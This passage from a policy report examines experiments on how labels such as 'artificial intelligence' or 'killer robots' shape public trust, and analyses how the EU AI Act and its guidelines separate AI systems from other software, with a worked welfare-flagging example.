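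The second experiment used two short stories from an earlier study of management by algorithm. In one, a system assigns a factory worker named Chris to check a machine part. In the other, it evaluates Chris's performance in a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. Each of 622 participants read one story, which called the decision-maker either by one of six names or "a manager". The text specified that the decision-maker acted without human intervention, so autonomy was the same under every name.

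The table gives average ratings for the six names that appear in both experiments. The first three columns come from the first experiment and use a five-point scale. The last two use a seven-point scale and concern the evaluation of Chris's work.

| Name | Complexity | Controllability | Human likeness | Fairness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 3.00 | 2.48 |
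| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 3.15 | 2.66 |
| Automated system | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.41 | 2.77 |
| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.38 | 3.04 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 | 3.06 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 4.05 | 3.67 |

A "sophisticated statistical model" was rated over a point higher than "artificial intelligence" for both fairness and trust, although both made the same decision in the same way. "Algorithm" also scored significantly higher than "artificial intelligence" on both measures, and "robot" scored significantly higher than it on trust. A human manager scored much higher than any of them, with 5.80 for fairness and 4.61 for trust.

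"Artificial intelligence" was both the most human-like name and the least trusted, but among the other five names, trust if anything rose with human likeness. "Computer program" seemed the least human and was the second least trusted. This is very weak evidence, because the five names had nearly equal scores for human likeness, but it doesn't support the idea that seeming human lowered trust in "artificial intelligence". Its reputation, or the fact that it sounds powerful and hard to control, could also explain the result.

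The effect of the name also depended on what the system did. When it assigned Chris a maintenance task, average fairness ratings stayed between 5.56 and 5.91 under all six names. Trust varied more, from 4.60 for the statistical model, now the lowest, to 5.28 for the computer program, now the highest. Participants responded much more to the system's task than to its name. Moving from evaluation to assignment raised the fairness rating of "artificial intelligence" by 2.6 points, more than twice the largest gap between any two names.

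The average score on one measure, procedural justice, hardly changed with the system's name in either story. Participants answered seven questions on it, such as whether Chris could appeal and whether the procedure was free of bias. Langer and colleagues suggest that effects on individual questions may have cancelled out. Another possibility is that these specific questions made people think about the procedure, while a general question about trust let them react to the name alone.

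Langer and colleagues also speculate that the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* might have reached fewer people if the title had said "computer programs" instead of "AI". They did not test this idea, though it is plausible and close to the question of what draws scrutiny. Their participants never said whether anyone should regulate the system, and low trust doesn't always lead to a demand for rules, because people may just ignore what they distrust.

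### Human-like wording in longer texts

Hou and colleagues changed how sentences described technologies while largely keeping the technologies' names. They took three published articles on language models and three on recommendation systems, including explainers by the internet company Cloudflare and the chip maker NVIDIA, and edited each toward human-like wording and toward plain wording. Some edits changed the verb, since "craft" suggests a person more strongly than "produce" does. Others changed who was acting, presenting AI either as an agent that produces content or as a tool that people use to produce it. Wording counted as plain only if it avoided both human-like verbs and presenting AI as an agent.

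Participants answered questions before and after reading, and Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below seven out of nine on a reading test. They then subtracted the change in opinion among people who read the plain version from the change among people who read the human-like version. This removes any shift that comes merely from reading about AI for half an hour.

The researchers used Bayes factors to interpret the remaining results. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. For worries about losing control of AI, with the two technologies combined, the factor was 7.14 in favour of no effect, so the answers were about seven times more probable if human-like wording made no difference than if it made some difference. A reader who had considered the two possibilities equally likely would now put the chance of no effect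 at about 88 percent. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, one above 10 is strong evidence, and one between a third and 3 is inconclusive.

Twelve of the thirteen combined outcomes showed moderate evidence for no effect, with factors between 3.82 and 9.17. The evidence was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

The result also depends on the size of effect that Hou and colleagues expected. They had to say in advance how large a real effect would probably be, and chose an eighth of the width of the answer scale, which is half a point on a five-point scale. At that setting, the data favoured no effect on seven of thirteen outcomes for language models alone and on ten for recommendation systems. When they halved the expected size, only two outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems still passed the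 threshold for favouring no effect. Hou and colleagues regard their conclusions as generally stable across these settings, which is fair in that no effect of wording emerged at any of them. But the data are much better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

The 97 people who read about the dangers of AI instead came to view AI's impact on society more negatively (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). The evidence favoured no change on three other outcomes and was inconclusive on the remaining eight.

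Loss of human control was one of the inconclusive outcomes even though the articles warned about it, probably because participants rated different statements about control before and after reading. The later statements, such as that people may become unable to turn AI off, were probably harder to agree with. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.29 to 0.75 points among readers of the neutral articles and by only 0.14 among readers of the warnings. The warnings may well have raised fears and offset part of the drop, but comparing these readers' ratings before and after could not show that. The main comparison, between human-like and plain wording, doesn't have this problem because both groups rated the same statements.

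The questionnaire may also have weakened the contrast. Every participant, including those who read the plain articles, had to consider "the AI system itself" as a possible culprit and AI systems that "act" in ways nobody understands. Some of this wording is human-like by the standard Hou and colleagues used to edit the articles, so readers of the plain versions were still exposed to it.

Hou and colleagues did not ask whether governments should regulate AI. Their closest question was how far testing can prevent flaws and harm. The answers are hard to translate into a policy view because a person who doubts that testing works might want more of it, want a ban, or give up on regulation.

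Their result agrees with two earlier studies they cite, in which human-like or trust-related language had no overall effect on people's judgments of AI products, though the effect may have varied with the product and the wording.

### "Killer robots"

Activists who want a treaty against autonomous weapons call their movement the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and critics have accused them of using the name to scare the public. In 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in an experiment that included questions about policy, and reported the results on the blog Duck of Minerva.

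The polling firm YouGov asked 1,000 Americans two questions. The first was how they felt about leaving targeting decisions to machines. Half read a version about weapons in dry military language, and the other half read a version about "lethal robots" that made the machines sound like soldiers. The second question was about a campaign to ban what was called either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots".

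Carpenter found almost no difference between the versions, and any difference was within the margin of error. A majority of respondents opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent of all respondents opposed them strongly. A majority also supported a campaign for a ban. She concluded that people fear these weapons because of what they do. She said campaigners had chosen the name mainly to interest the media, which seems to have worked.

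With 500 people in each half, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a modest effect of the name. It is still good evidence that the name did not create the opposition. A more serious limitation is that the plain version was alarming too. A machine that decides whom to kill may worry people so much that no name could worry them more. The result might not carry over to a warehouse robot or a trading program, which gives readers less reason to worry.

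Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young later examined whether science fiction was responsible, and summarised their findings for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. A random half answered this question before the questions about weapons, to remind them of the films. Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder strengthened their opposition.

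The difference between fans and others could have many causes, since nobody assigned people to watch films. The reminder's effect is better evidence because its timing was random. It suggests that a label affects people who already associate it with a vivid story. Young and Carpenter stress that such fans are a small part of the population. They may be more common among technology journalists or people who volunteer to testify at a hearing, but these studies didn't test that. The two summaries appear to draw on the same survey, so their agreement about the name shouldn't count as two separate results.

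Michael Horowitz's *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) challenges the idea that the public firmly opposes autonomous weapons. In his experiments, Americans became more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them to protect American troops. He advises modesty in claims about public opinion on a technology that people have never encountered.

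Carpenter and Horowitz disagree about method as much as about weapons. A bare question measures the reaction people already have, which is probably what a politician hears at a public meeting. A scenario measures what they think when given particular facts, so the answers depend partly on which facts the researcher chooses. A scenario that mentions soldiers' lives but not the civilians whom the machine might misidentify pushes respondents toward one answer. If it mentions neither, they rely on what they already have in mind, possibly something from a film. Both approaches are legitimate, but only scenarios can show how much a name matters compared with information about risk. Horowitz's results suggest that such information can change opinion a good deal, whereas Carpenter found that the name had hardly any effect.

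### Outrage when a machine discriminates

All of these studies measure opinions about a machine in general or before anything has gone wrong. Scrutiny often begins after harm, when people react to machines differently. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies on hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less inclined to hold the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to perceived motive, since people assume that a biased manager is prejudiced but don't think an algorithm has anything against women.

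Together with the example of Chris's call centre, this shows that people trust a human manager more than any machine to evaluate staff, yet are angrier at the human when the decision is discriminatory. A company could therefore face more suspicion when it introduces an automated system but less outrage when the system does harm.

If perceived motive explains outrage, a more human-like algorithm should provoke more of it, because people could more easily imagine that it meant harm. That would support the human-likeness explanation of scrutiny, and embedded automation, which nobody suspects of malice, would provoke the least outrage. The evidence from Hou and colleagues doesn't support this prediction. Their participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various mishaps, and on average put the AI system last. Articles that described the AI system in human-like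 terms did not change its rank, with a Bayes factor of 7.32 in favour of no effect. However, the mishaps were mostly errors and misuse, where motive is barely relevant, so the result may not apply to discrimination.

### Why the results differ

These results may differ because participants had different amounts of other information. In the first experiment by Langer and colleagues, participants had only the name to go on. In the second, a few sentences about Chris's job made the task matter far more than the name. Readers in the study by Hou and colleagues had seven or eight pages of substantive material, and the wording had no clear effect. This pattern fits Langer and colleagues' suggestion that telling people how a system works, or how often it is right, may reduce the effect of its name.

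Most people know about most machines only from a headline, so an experiment that gives participants only a name is more realistic than it may seem. Legislators and their staff, at least in principle, also get briefings and hearings. This suggests that names influence public attention more than the details of a statute, but the experiments differ in too many respects to establish this. Langer and colleagues varied names and measured impressions, whereas Hou and colleagues varied verbs and measured opinions about society. Nobody has varied only the amount of information participants receive.

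A name may also affect policy views less than it affects impressions. If a name raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations, and the correlation that Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for slowing AI were entirely causal, that support would rise by about 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.15 points on their seven-point scale. An effect of that size might matter in a close vote, but none of these experiments was large enough to detect it reliably. An experiment comparing two groups needs roughly 1,600 people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations.

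None of these experiments could detect an effect that builds up over years, because each exposed people to a name or a text only once, for an hour at most. By 2026, participants had also spent years hearing AI described in human-like terms before the experiment began, and a few pages of plain description could hardly undo that.

### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would describe one system and change one thing about it at a time. The chemical plant's emergency shutdown would suit this test because few people have an opinion about it. Some participants would read about an "AI system", others about a "safety robot" and others about an "automatic shutdown system". Independently of the name, they would read either that the system "decides" the plant is in danger or that it closes the valves when a reading passes a limit. The descriptions would also vary in whether an operator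 has to approve the shutdown, and whether a failure could injure one worker or kill hundreds of people in the nearby town.

Participants would then answer a question for each sense of scrutiny: whether they would read a news story about the system, whether a safety law should cover it, and which duties its owner should have, from keeping records to obtaining a licence. Many people seem to rate everything as needing regulation, so it would help to make participants choose between systems to show their priorities. The conjoint design that Lundgren and Tallberg used for regulatory proposals could be adapted to compare machines, for example by asking participants which of two sites they would send their only inspector to.

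The answers would allow the effects of the name, the human-like wording, the autonomy and the possible harm to be compared on a common scale. If participants sent the inspector to the deadlier plant whatever its software was called, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that human-like framing drives scrutiny, at least as an account of public opinion. If they chose the "robot" that could hurt one person over the "shutdown system" that could kill hundreds, the hypothesis would have its first strong support. Surveying the same people again after several weeks of news stories with human-like or plain wording would test the effect of repeated exposure, and surveying legislative staff would test a group closer to the people who write the laws.

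## How the EU AI Act separates AI from other software

The main duties of the EU AI Act apply only to an "AI system", as Article 3(1) defines it. They don't apply to a program outside that definition, whatever it does and whomever it harms. Falling outside the definition can spare a company large fines. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, gives the maximums as 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices and 3 percent for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. Lawmakers rewrote the definition several times between 2021 and 2024. The versions differ mainly in how they treat techniques, and none includes a test of possible harm.

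### From a list of techniques to inference

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list included machine learning, "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods", and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The last group covers expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists.

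A trend line in a spreadsheet is a statistical approach, so this definition could cover much ordinary office software. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission proposes new artificial intelligence regulation* (2021) remarked on how broad the terms were. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) welcomed the list because "It includes everything", while Christofides's post *The EU wants to regulate statistics* objected to it for the same reason. A broad list makes sense if harm depends on how software is used, because an unfair refusal of credit does just as much harm when an old formula produces it.

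The Council, where member states' governments negotiate, began to narrow the definition within months. Its November 2021 draft required a system to work by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) says in an introductory note that this was partly meant to keep out traditional software "normally not considered as artificial intelligence". This is unusually direct evidence that the label influenced the scope of the law, because the reason given is that people don't usually call such software AI, not that it is safe. However, the phrase "normally not considered as artificial intelligence" never became the legal test, and the note also gives legal clarity as a reason for the change.

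Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected to this approach in *Wired* in March 2022. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she thought it was a mistake to restrict AI to "complex" machine learning or to reasoning "ordinarily understood" to be intelligent, because this could lead to a lack of oversight. A supplier could avoid the duties by using a cruder technique, or by persuading a regulator that its product was just statistics. Bryson wanted a simple, broad definition, but not one so broad that it pushed companies and governments to use "the second-best system. Or third." That danger seems at least as great with a narrow definition, because buyers could escape the rules by choosing a worse tool.

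The Council of the European Union narrowed the definition of AI in its final negotiating text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). The text limited AI to systems developed through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to distinguish it from "more classical software systems". It also removed Annex I, including the separate category for statistics. Wilson Sonsini's *Council of the EU proposes amendments to draft AI Act* (2022) reported that a system also had to operate with "elements of autonomy".

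BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, called this version's focused definition of AI "highly positive", partly because its mention of autonomy matched the work of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. BusinessEurope's members had an interest in a law that covered fewer products, but a shared international definition also saves companies trouble. The federation also complained that the high-risk categories overlapped with existing product safety laws.

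The Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023 (European Parliament, 2024). The new definition followed the OECD's, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*. It covered a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that could generate outputs influencing physical or virtual environments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI amendments approved* (2023) interpreted this as a focus on machine-learning capabilities, but the clause does not require machine learning. On its own, it would cover a chemical plant's hand-coded emergency shutdown system, which acts without a person and influences a physical environment.

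The final Act of 2024 closely follows the OECD's revised wording. It keeps the Parliament's phrase about autonomy but restores the Council's requirement that the system "infers".

| Text | Test of technique | Test of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Any technique on the list, including statistics and search | None |
| Council, November 2022 | Machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches | "Elements of autonomy" |
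| Parliament, June 2023 | None in the definition | "Varying levels of autonomy" |
| Final Act, 2024 | The system must infer how to generate outputs | "Varying levels of autonomy" |

Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls the finished law "rock-solid" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025). That judgment covers the whole Act, not just its definition of AI.

### What the seven elements require

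The European Commission had to publish guidance on how to apply the definition. It released a draft in February 2025 and adopted the final version on 29 July. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

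| Element | What it means | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum or biological computers | Almost nothing |
| Autonomy | Has "some degree of independence" from people | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| Adaptiveness | "May" go on learning after release | Nothing, because it is optional |
| Objectives | Works towards goals, whether a developer stated them or they emerged from training data | Very little |
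| Inference | Works out from its input how to generate outputs | Software that only follows rules written by people |
| Outputs | Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Little, because ordinary software can produce these too |
| Influence | Can affect physical or virtual environments | Purely passive systems |

The autonomy test is very easy to pass. A program that waits for someone to type in data still passes if it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly, so a mortgage calculator would probably pass. A system near the bottom of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale would pass as easily as one at the top, although the European Commission tells providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight.

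The Act therefore distinguishes AI from other software almost entirely by whether a system infers, and the Commission calls inference a "key, indispensable condition". The Commission also describes inference as key to a system's autonomy. This may be true of trained models, but the plant's shutdown system closes valves without human approval even though it does not infer anything.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, uses "inference" to mean both obtaining an output from an input when a system is in use and deriving the model or algorithm from inputs or data when a developer is building it. The Commission takes the words "infers how to generate outputs" in Article 3(1) to refer to the building stage. This prevents a developer from avoiding the Act by freezing a trained model before selling it. However, two programs that do identical arithmetic can have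 different legal status because their developers arrived at the numbers in them differently.

The recital lists two families of techniques that enable inference: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It then excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Data Protection Report argues that this is contradictory, because people also write the rules of an expert system.

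One way to reconcile the two passages is to look at what the program does with the rules. Suppose a doctor enters one rule that fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis, and another that suspected meningitis requires urgent tests. An expert system can combine them and conclude that a patient with both symptoms needs urgent tests, although nobody wrote that conclusion. A simple program carries out its steps in order. However, a programmer could get the same advice from a few ordinary "if" statements, so this distinction would be hard to apply.

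Of the four systems compared at the start, the companion chatbot and the driverless taxi clearly meet the Act's definition of AI because both rely on trained models. The trading program meets it if it uses a trained model, but may not if a programmer wrote all its rules. The emergency shutdown program, whose rules are hand-written, almost certainly doesn't meet it, despite its autonomy and the harm its failure could cause.

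Human likeness doesn't affect any of these results. "Learning" and "reasoning" are words for human abilities, but the guidelines use them for techniques, and adding a face or a voice to a machine would not change its status. The definition is evidence against the idea that lawmakers based the Act's scope on how human a system seems, and it doesn't track how autonomous or risky a system is either.

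### The four exclusions

Paragraphs 40 to 51 of the European Commission's guidelines describe systems that fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The Commission accepts that some of them can infer "in a narrow manner" but considers their ability to analyse patterns and adjust their output too limited to meet the definition.

| Excluded group | Example | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for improving mathematical optimisation | Machine learning that speeds up a weather simulation or allocates satellite bandwidth | They infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing" |
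| Basic data processing | Database filters, standard spreadsheets, sales charts | They follow fixed instructions or only describe data |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that uses hand-written rules | They do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

None of these reasons concerns harm. The definition excludes both the chess program, where a fault would only lose a game, and the bandwidth system, where a fault might cut off a ship in distress.

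The Commission suggests that a system may be basic data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This fits the idea that newer systems get more scrutiny. Data Protection Report offers a possible justification, that the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose dangers nobody fully understands yet. Long use gives engineers time to find faults, but it doesn't show that a method is harmless, especially if the people it harms never learn that a formula was involved.

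The Act also regulates older systems less strictly, a pattern Huber described in American risk regulation. Under the original timetable, a high-risk system on the market before 2 August 2026 would be exempt from the high-risk duties until someone substantially modified it, unless a public authority used it.

The guidelines don't apply the idea of long use consistently. The Commission's examples of AI include spam filters that learn from labelled emails, which have been common for more than twenty years, and "early generation expert systems" for medical diagnosis, which date from the 1970s. Both would be strong candidates for exclusion if long use made a technique ordinary. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that length of use should be irrelevant.

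The exclusion of simple predictors covers systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. Suppose a company trains a large neural network to predict which tenants will miss their rent, and the network is no more accurate than a simple rule based on averages. Taken literally, the exclusion would free the company from the Act because its network performed poorly. Schuett found the same flaw in definitions of AI that require a system to achieve its goals. The Commission probably meant to exclude only methods that are themselves simple, since its examples are all trivial, such as forecasting a shop's daily sales from past averages.

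The guidelines classify some similar programs differently. A minimax chess program searches through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies to each, and so on for several turns. It scores the resulting positions with a formula and chooses the move that leaves it best off if the opponent plays well. The guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that count as AI, but nine paragraphs later they exclude a minimax program because it applies predefined rules without learning from data. An expert system does the same, yet the Commission counts it as AI. The guidelines later mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems that qualify.

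The reasoning applied to a chess program also determines the status of software that schedules operations or assesses insurance claims, where a mistake matters much more. This weakens the possible defence that every legal boundary has awkward cases and that nobody needs to regulate a chess program. Data Protection Report concludes that the examples lack "an obvious underlying logic", which seems right.

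### Is logistic regression AI?

The exclusion with the largest practical consequences may be the brief one in paragraph 42 on logistic regression. Logistic regression is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A computer uses past cases to find a weight for each fact about the borrower, so that the weighted sum predicts repayment as well as possible. Banks use the method for credit scores, and insurers use it to decide whom to cover and at what price.

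Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation or that speed up and approximate well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean that the definition excludes regression itself, or only software that speeds it up. Data Protection Report expected the financial industry to welcome the first reading because many credit and insurance systems would then avoid the high-risk duties. It warned that regulators and courts might not accept that reading.

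The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the paragraph narrowly. It relies on paragraph 45, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that improve a system's computational performance with adjustments to its "decision making models". On this view, the Act does not cover regression used to make a computer simulation run faster, but does cover regression used to help decide who receives welfare benefits. ICCL also points out that, under Recital 12, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". The word "or" suggests that any one of these is enough, so it makes little sense for the Commission to say that regression can infer but is still basic data processing.

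Paragraph 45 gives only limited support to this reading. It refers to systems that adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way", but an office may fit a regression once and then leave its weights unchanged for years. A better argument for the ICCL's conclusion is that the Commission counts supervised learning (learning from examples labelled with the correct answers) as an AI technique, and fitting a logistic regression to old loan records is supervised learning. The ICCL's reading is probably the better one, but a bank could quote the guidelines to defend the other.

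### Three ways to flag a welfare applicant

Suppose a welfare office flags some applicants for a fraud check, which delays their payments by a month. One applicant has filed two late reports and changed address once. The office could use any of three programs to decide whom to flag.

The first program gives each applicant 4 points for every late report and 3 for every change of address, values that officials chose themselves. It flags anyone with more than 10 points. This applicant has two late reports and one change of address, which gives her 4×2 + 3×1 = 11 points, so the program flags her.

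The second uses logistic regression. A computer has calculated, from past cases, a starting value of −3 and weights of 1.2 for each late report and 0.9 for each change of address. The applicant's score is −3 + 1.2×2 + 0.9×1 = 0.3. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this to a probability of about 0.57. The office flags anyone above 0.5, so it flags her again.

The third program is a more complex learned model that combines several hundred decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the applicant's data. Suppose it also estimates her probability of fraud to be above 0.5.

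| Program | Origin of the rule | Result | Is it an "AI system"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set points | Officials chose it | Flagged | Probably not |
| Logistic regression | A computer derived it from past cases | Flagged | Disputed, but probably yes |
| Complex learned model | A computer derived it from past cases | Flagged | Yes |

The points rule and the regression give the same result for every applicant, not just this one. The regression gives a probability above 0.5 only when its score is above zero, which means 1.2 times the number of late reports plus 0.9 times the number of address changes must exceed 3. Dividing by 0.3 gives the officials' rule of 4 points for each late report, 3 for each address change, and a threshold of 10. Because the two programs flag the same people, they do the same harm. Their legal status may differ, though, because officials chose one set of numbers and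 a computer derived the other.

The regression is no harder to explain than the points system, since an official can show the applicant either calculation on half a page. The regression's weights might reflect bias in past investigations, but officials can also write their own prejudices into a points system. Lawmakers have a better reason to impose stricter duties on the complex model, because perhaps nobody could tell the applicant why it flagged her. A definition based on whether people can explain a decision would therefore separate the complex model from the other two. The EU's definition probably draws the line between the points system and the regression instead.

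The guidelines do not clearly rule out treating even the points program as AI. If the officials based the points on the experience of senior fraud investigators, someone could argue that the program is a small expert system. The argument would be weak, because adding up points involves no reasoning beyond the rule itself.

### Only the first filter

The Commission would probably reply to this example that the definition was never meant to measure risk. The Act does that in a later step, based on what a system is for. It bans a few practices outright, imposes its main safety duties on listed high-risk uses and products, and requires some other systems to be identified as AI. According to paragraph 63 of the guidelines, the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. A program that assesses applicants for benefits is high-risk even if it uses the same technique as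 a spam filter, which is an AI system that faces no requirements.

In practice, firms may not begin with the Act's definition of AI, which some people think is too broad. Data Protection Report advises them to check first whether a tool's use is on the high-risk list, and to consider whether the tool counts as AI only if its use is listed.

The Act's list of uses applies only to systems that first meet its definition of AI. The list includes systems that evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", but a system that does this with hand-set points is not covered because it falls outside the definition. The four exclusions from the definition therefore matter mainly for uses that lawmakers had already judged to be dangerous or wrong. They make almost no difference to harmless software, which would have had no duties anyway.

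The main reason to accept some exclusions, even in those uses, is the cost of complying with the duties. Inside Global Tech reported that the 2021 proposal would impose administrative costs of around 10 percent of a high-risk system's value. A small welfare office might reasonably object to preparing technical documentation for a spreadsheet that adds up points. Lawmakers could lighten the duties for simple programs, which would also be easier to test, rather than remove the duties entirely through an exclusion.

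The list of uses also omits some fields, such as securities trading, so even a trading program that clearly counts as AI avoids the high-risk duties. Some systems with a listed use can claim an exemption under Article 6(3), for example if they only format documents or route files to a person. The welfare programs probably couldn't claim it. According to VinciWorks' *EU publishes landmark high-risk AI guidance as compliance clock resets*, systems that identify risk indicators are likely to lose the exemption, and those that profile individuals generally can't use it. The law firm Osborne Clarke also expects the exemption to be narrower than many providers assume.

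An applicant flagged by hand-set points may still have some protection under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that technology makes about people without meaningful human involvement, so it applies based on what a system does (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

The office might object that the program only raises a flag and that an official makes the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency that calculated probability scores for banks. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that the court treated the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If officials almost always follow the flag, the same reasoning could apply to all three welfare programs. The GDPR can therefore regulate automated decisions without defining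 AI, though it doesn't replace the AI Act's duties on testing and documentation.

### Guidelines and court cases in 2026

The boundary was still unsettled in late 2026. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in May and adopted final ones on transparency on 20 July (Mayer Brown, 2026), but it does not appear to have revised its guidelines on the definition of AI.

Lawmakers also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes "targeted amendments", published on 24 July 2026, that simplify some requirements and delay others. The same law changes the EU's rules on machinery. The duties for listed high-risk uses, including access to essential services, will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. A welfare office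 therefore has until then to determine whether its regression counts as AI under the Act.

The first court cases are unlikely to help much. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) identifies two, both from Bulgaria. One began when the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025).

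A Sofia court sent the EU's Court of Justice 17 questions about the dispute. In several of them, it used "artificial intelligence" and "automated decisions" almost interchangeably, and it never asked what counts as an AI system under Article 3(1), as the CJEU's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) shows. The definition matters because a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff looks like basic data processing. If it isn't an AI system, the customer's argument fails before any court considers the right to an explanation. The CJEU's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) records that the Sofia court later sent another request in a dispute between the same parties, which the Court of Justice rejected in December 2025 for lack of sufficient information.

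The other case Smith identifies is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert witness used software to help prepare a report. The Sofia court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can count as high-risk when a judge relies on the report. EU Law Radar lists the case as pending and doubts that the software fits the wording of the high-risk list, which refers to systems used by or for judicial authorities. The Court of Justice could therefore answer without deciding whether the software is AI. Smith also thinks neither case can yet succeed under Article 86. For now, companies and regulators have only the Commission's non-binding guidelines to help them interpret "infers".

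## Other laws that define their subject by name, function or human likeness

The EU AI Act's definition doesn't compare machines with people, but many earlier definitions of AI did. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) measured how common the comparison was, using a scheme from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. The scheme sorts definitions by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they use a human standard or an ideal of correct reasoning and effective action. The Alan Turing Institute's definition uses a human standard, because it refers to things that "require intelligence when done by humans". Google's definition, "computer programming that learns and adapts", doesn't mention people.

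Researchers mostly preferred the ideal standard. In a survey of 98 AI researchers, 18 wrote a definition, and 72 percent of those definitions used an ideal. In a second survey, 86 researchers chose among four definitions, and 65 percent picked one of the two based on an ideal. Krafft and colleagues then read 40 policy documents published between 2017 and 2019 by governments, companies and non-profit groups. Of the definitions in these documents, 57 percent emphasised a comparison with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

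To check this sorting, Krafft and colleagues searched the definitions for the word "human" and found it in 62 percent of the policy definitions and 28 percent of the researchers' definitions. This check is less reliable than it looks because a definition can contain the word without comparing a system to humans. The OECD definition that they recommend refers to "human-defined objectives", so their search would have flagged it. The hand-sorted figures are better evidence, though 18 definitions is a small sample and the policy documents were guidance rather than statutes.

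Krafft and colleagues worry that officials who think of AI as an artificial mind will overlook the software already in use. In the first survey, 80 percent of researchers agreed that automated number-plate readers are AI, and 74 percent agreed that software that compares faces with police booking photos is. An earlier study by some of the same team found that city employees did not count either as AI. This makes the worry plausible, but none of these studies examined whether an official's definition of AI affected a later decision.

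### Nevada drops the comparison with people

In 2011 Nevada became the first American state to pass a law on self-driving cars. The Nevada Revised Statutes (*NRS 482A.020*, 2011) defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to enable a machine "to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The bill, as Stanford CIS quoted it that April, defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors, and [GPS] coordinates to drive itself".

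Read literally, the first definition covers a parking assistant, which steers into a space much as a driver would. It might not cover a car that drove in a way no human could, such as by exchanging radio signals with other cars so that none had to stop at a junction. The GPS requirement could also exclude a car that navigated by cameras and a stored map.

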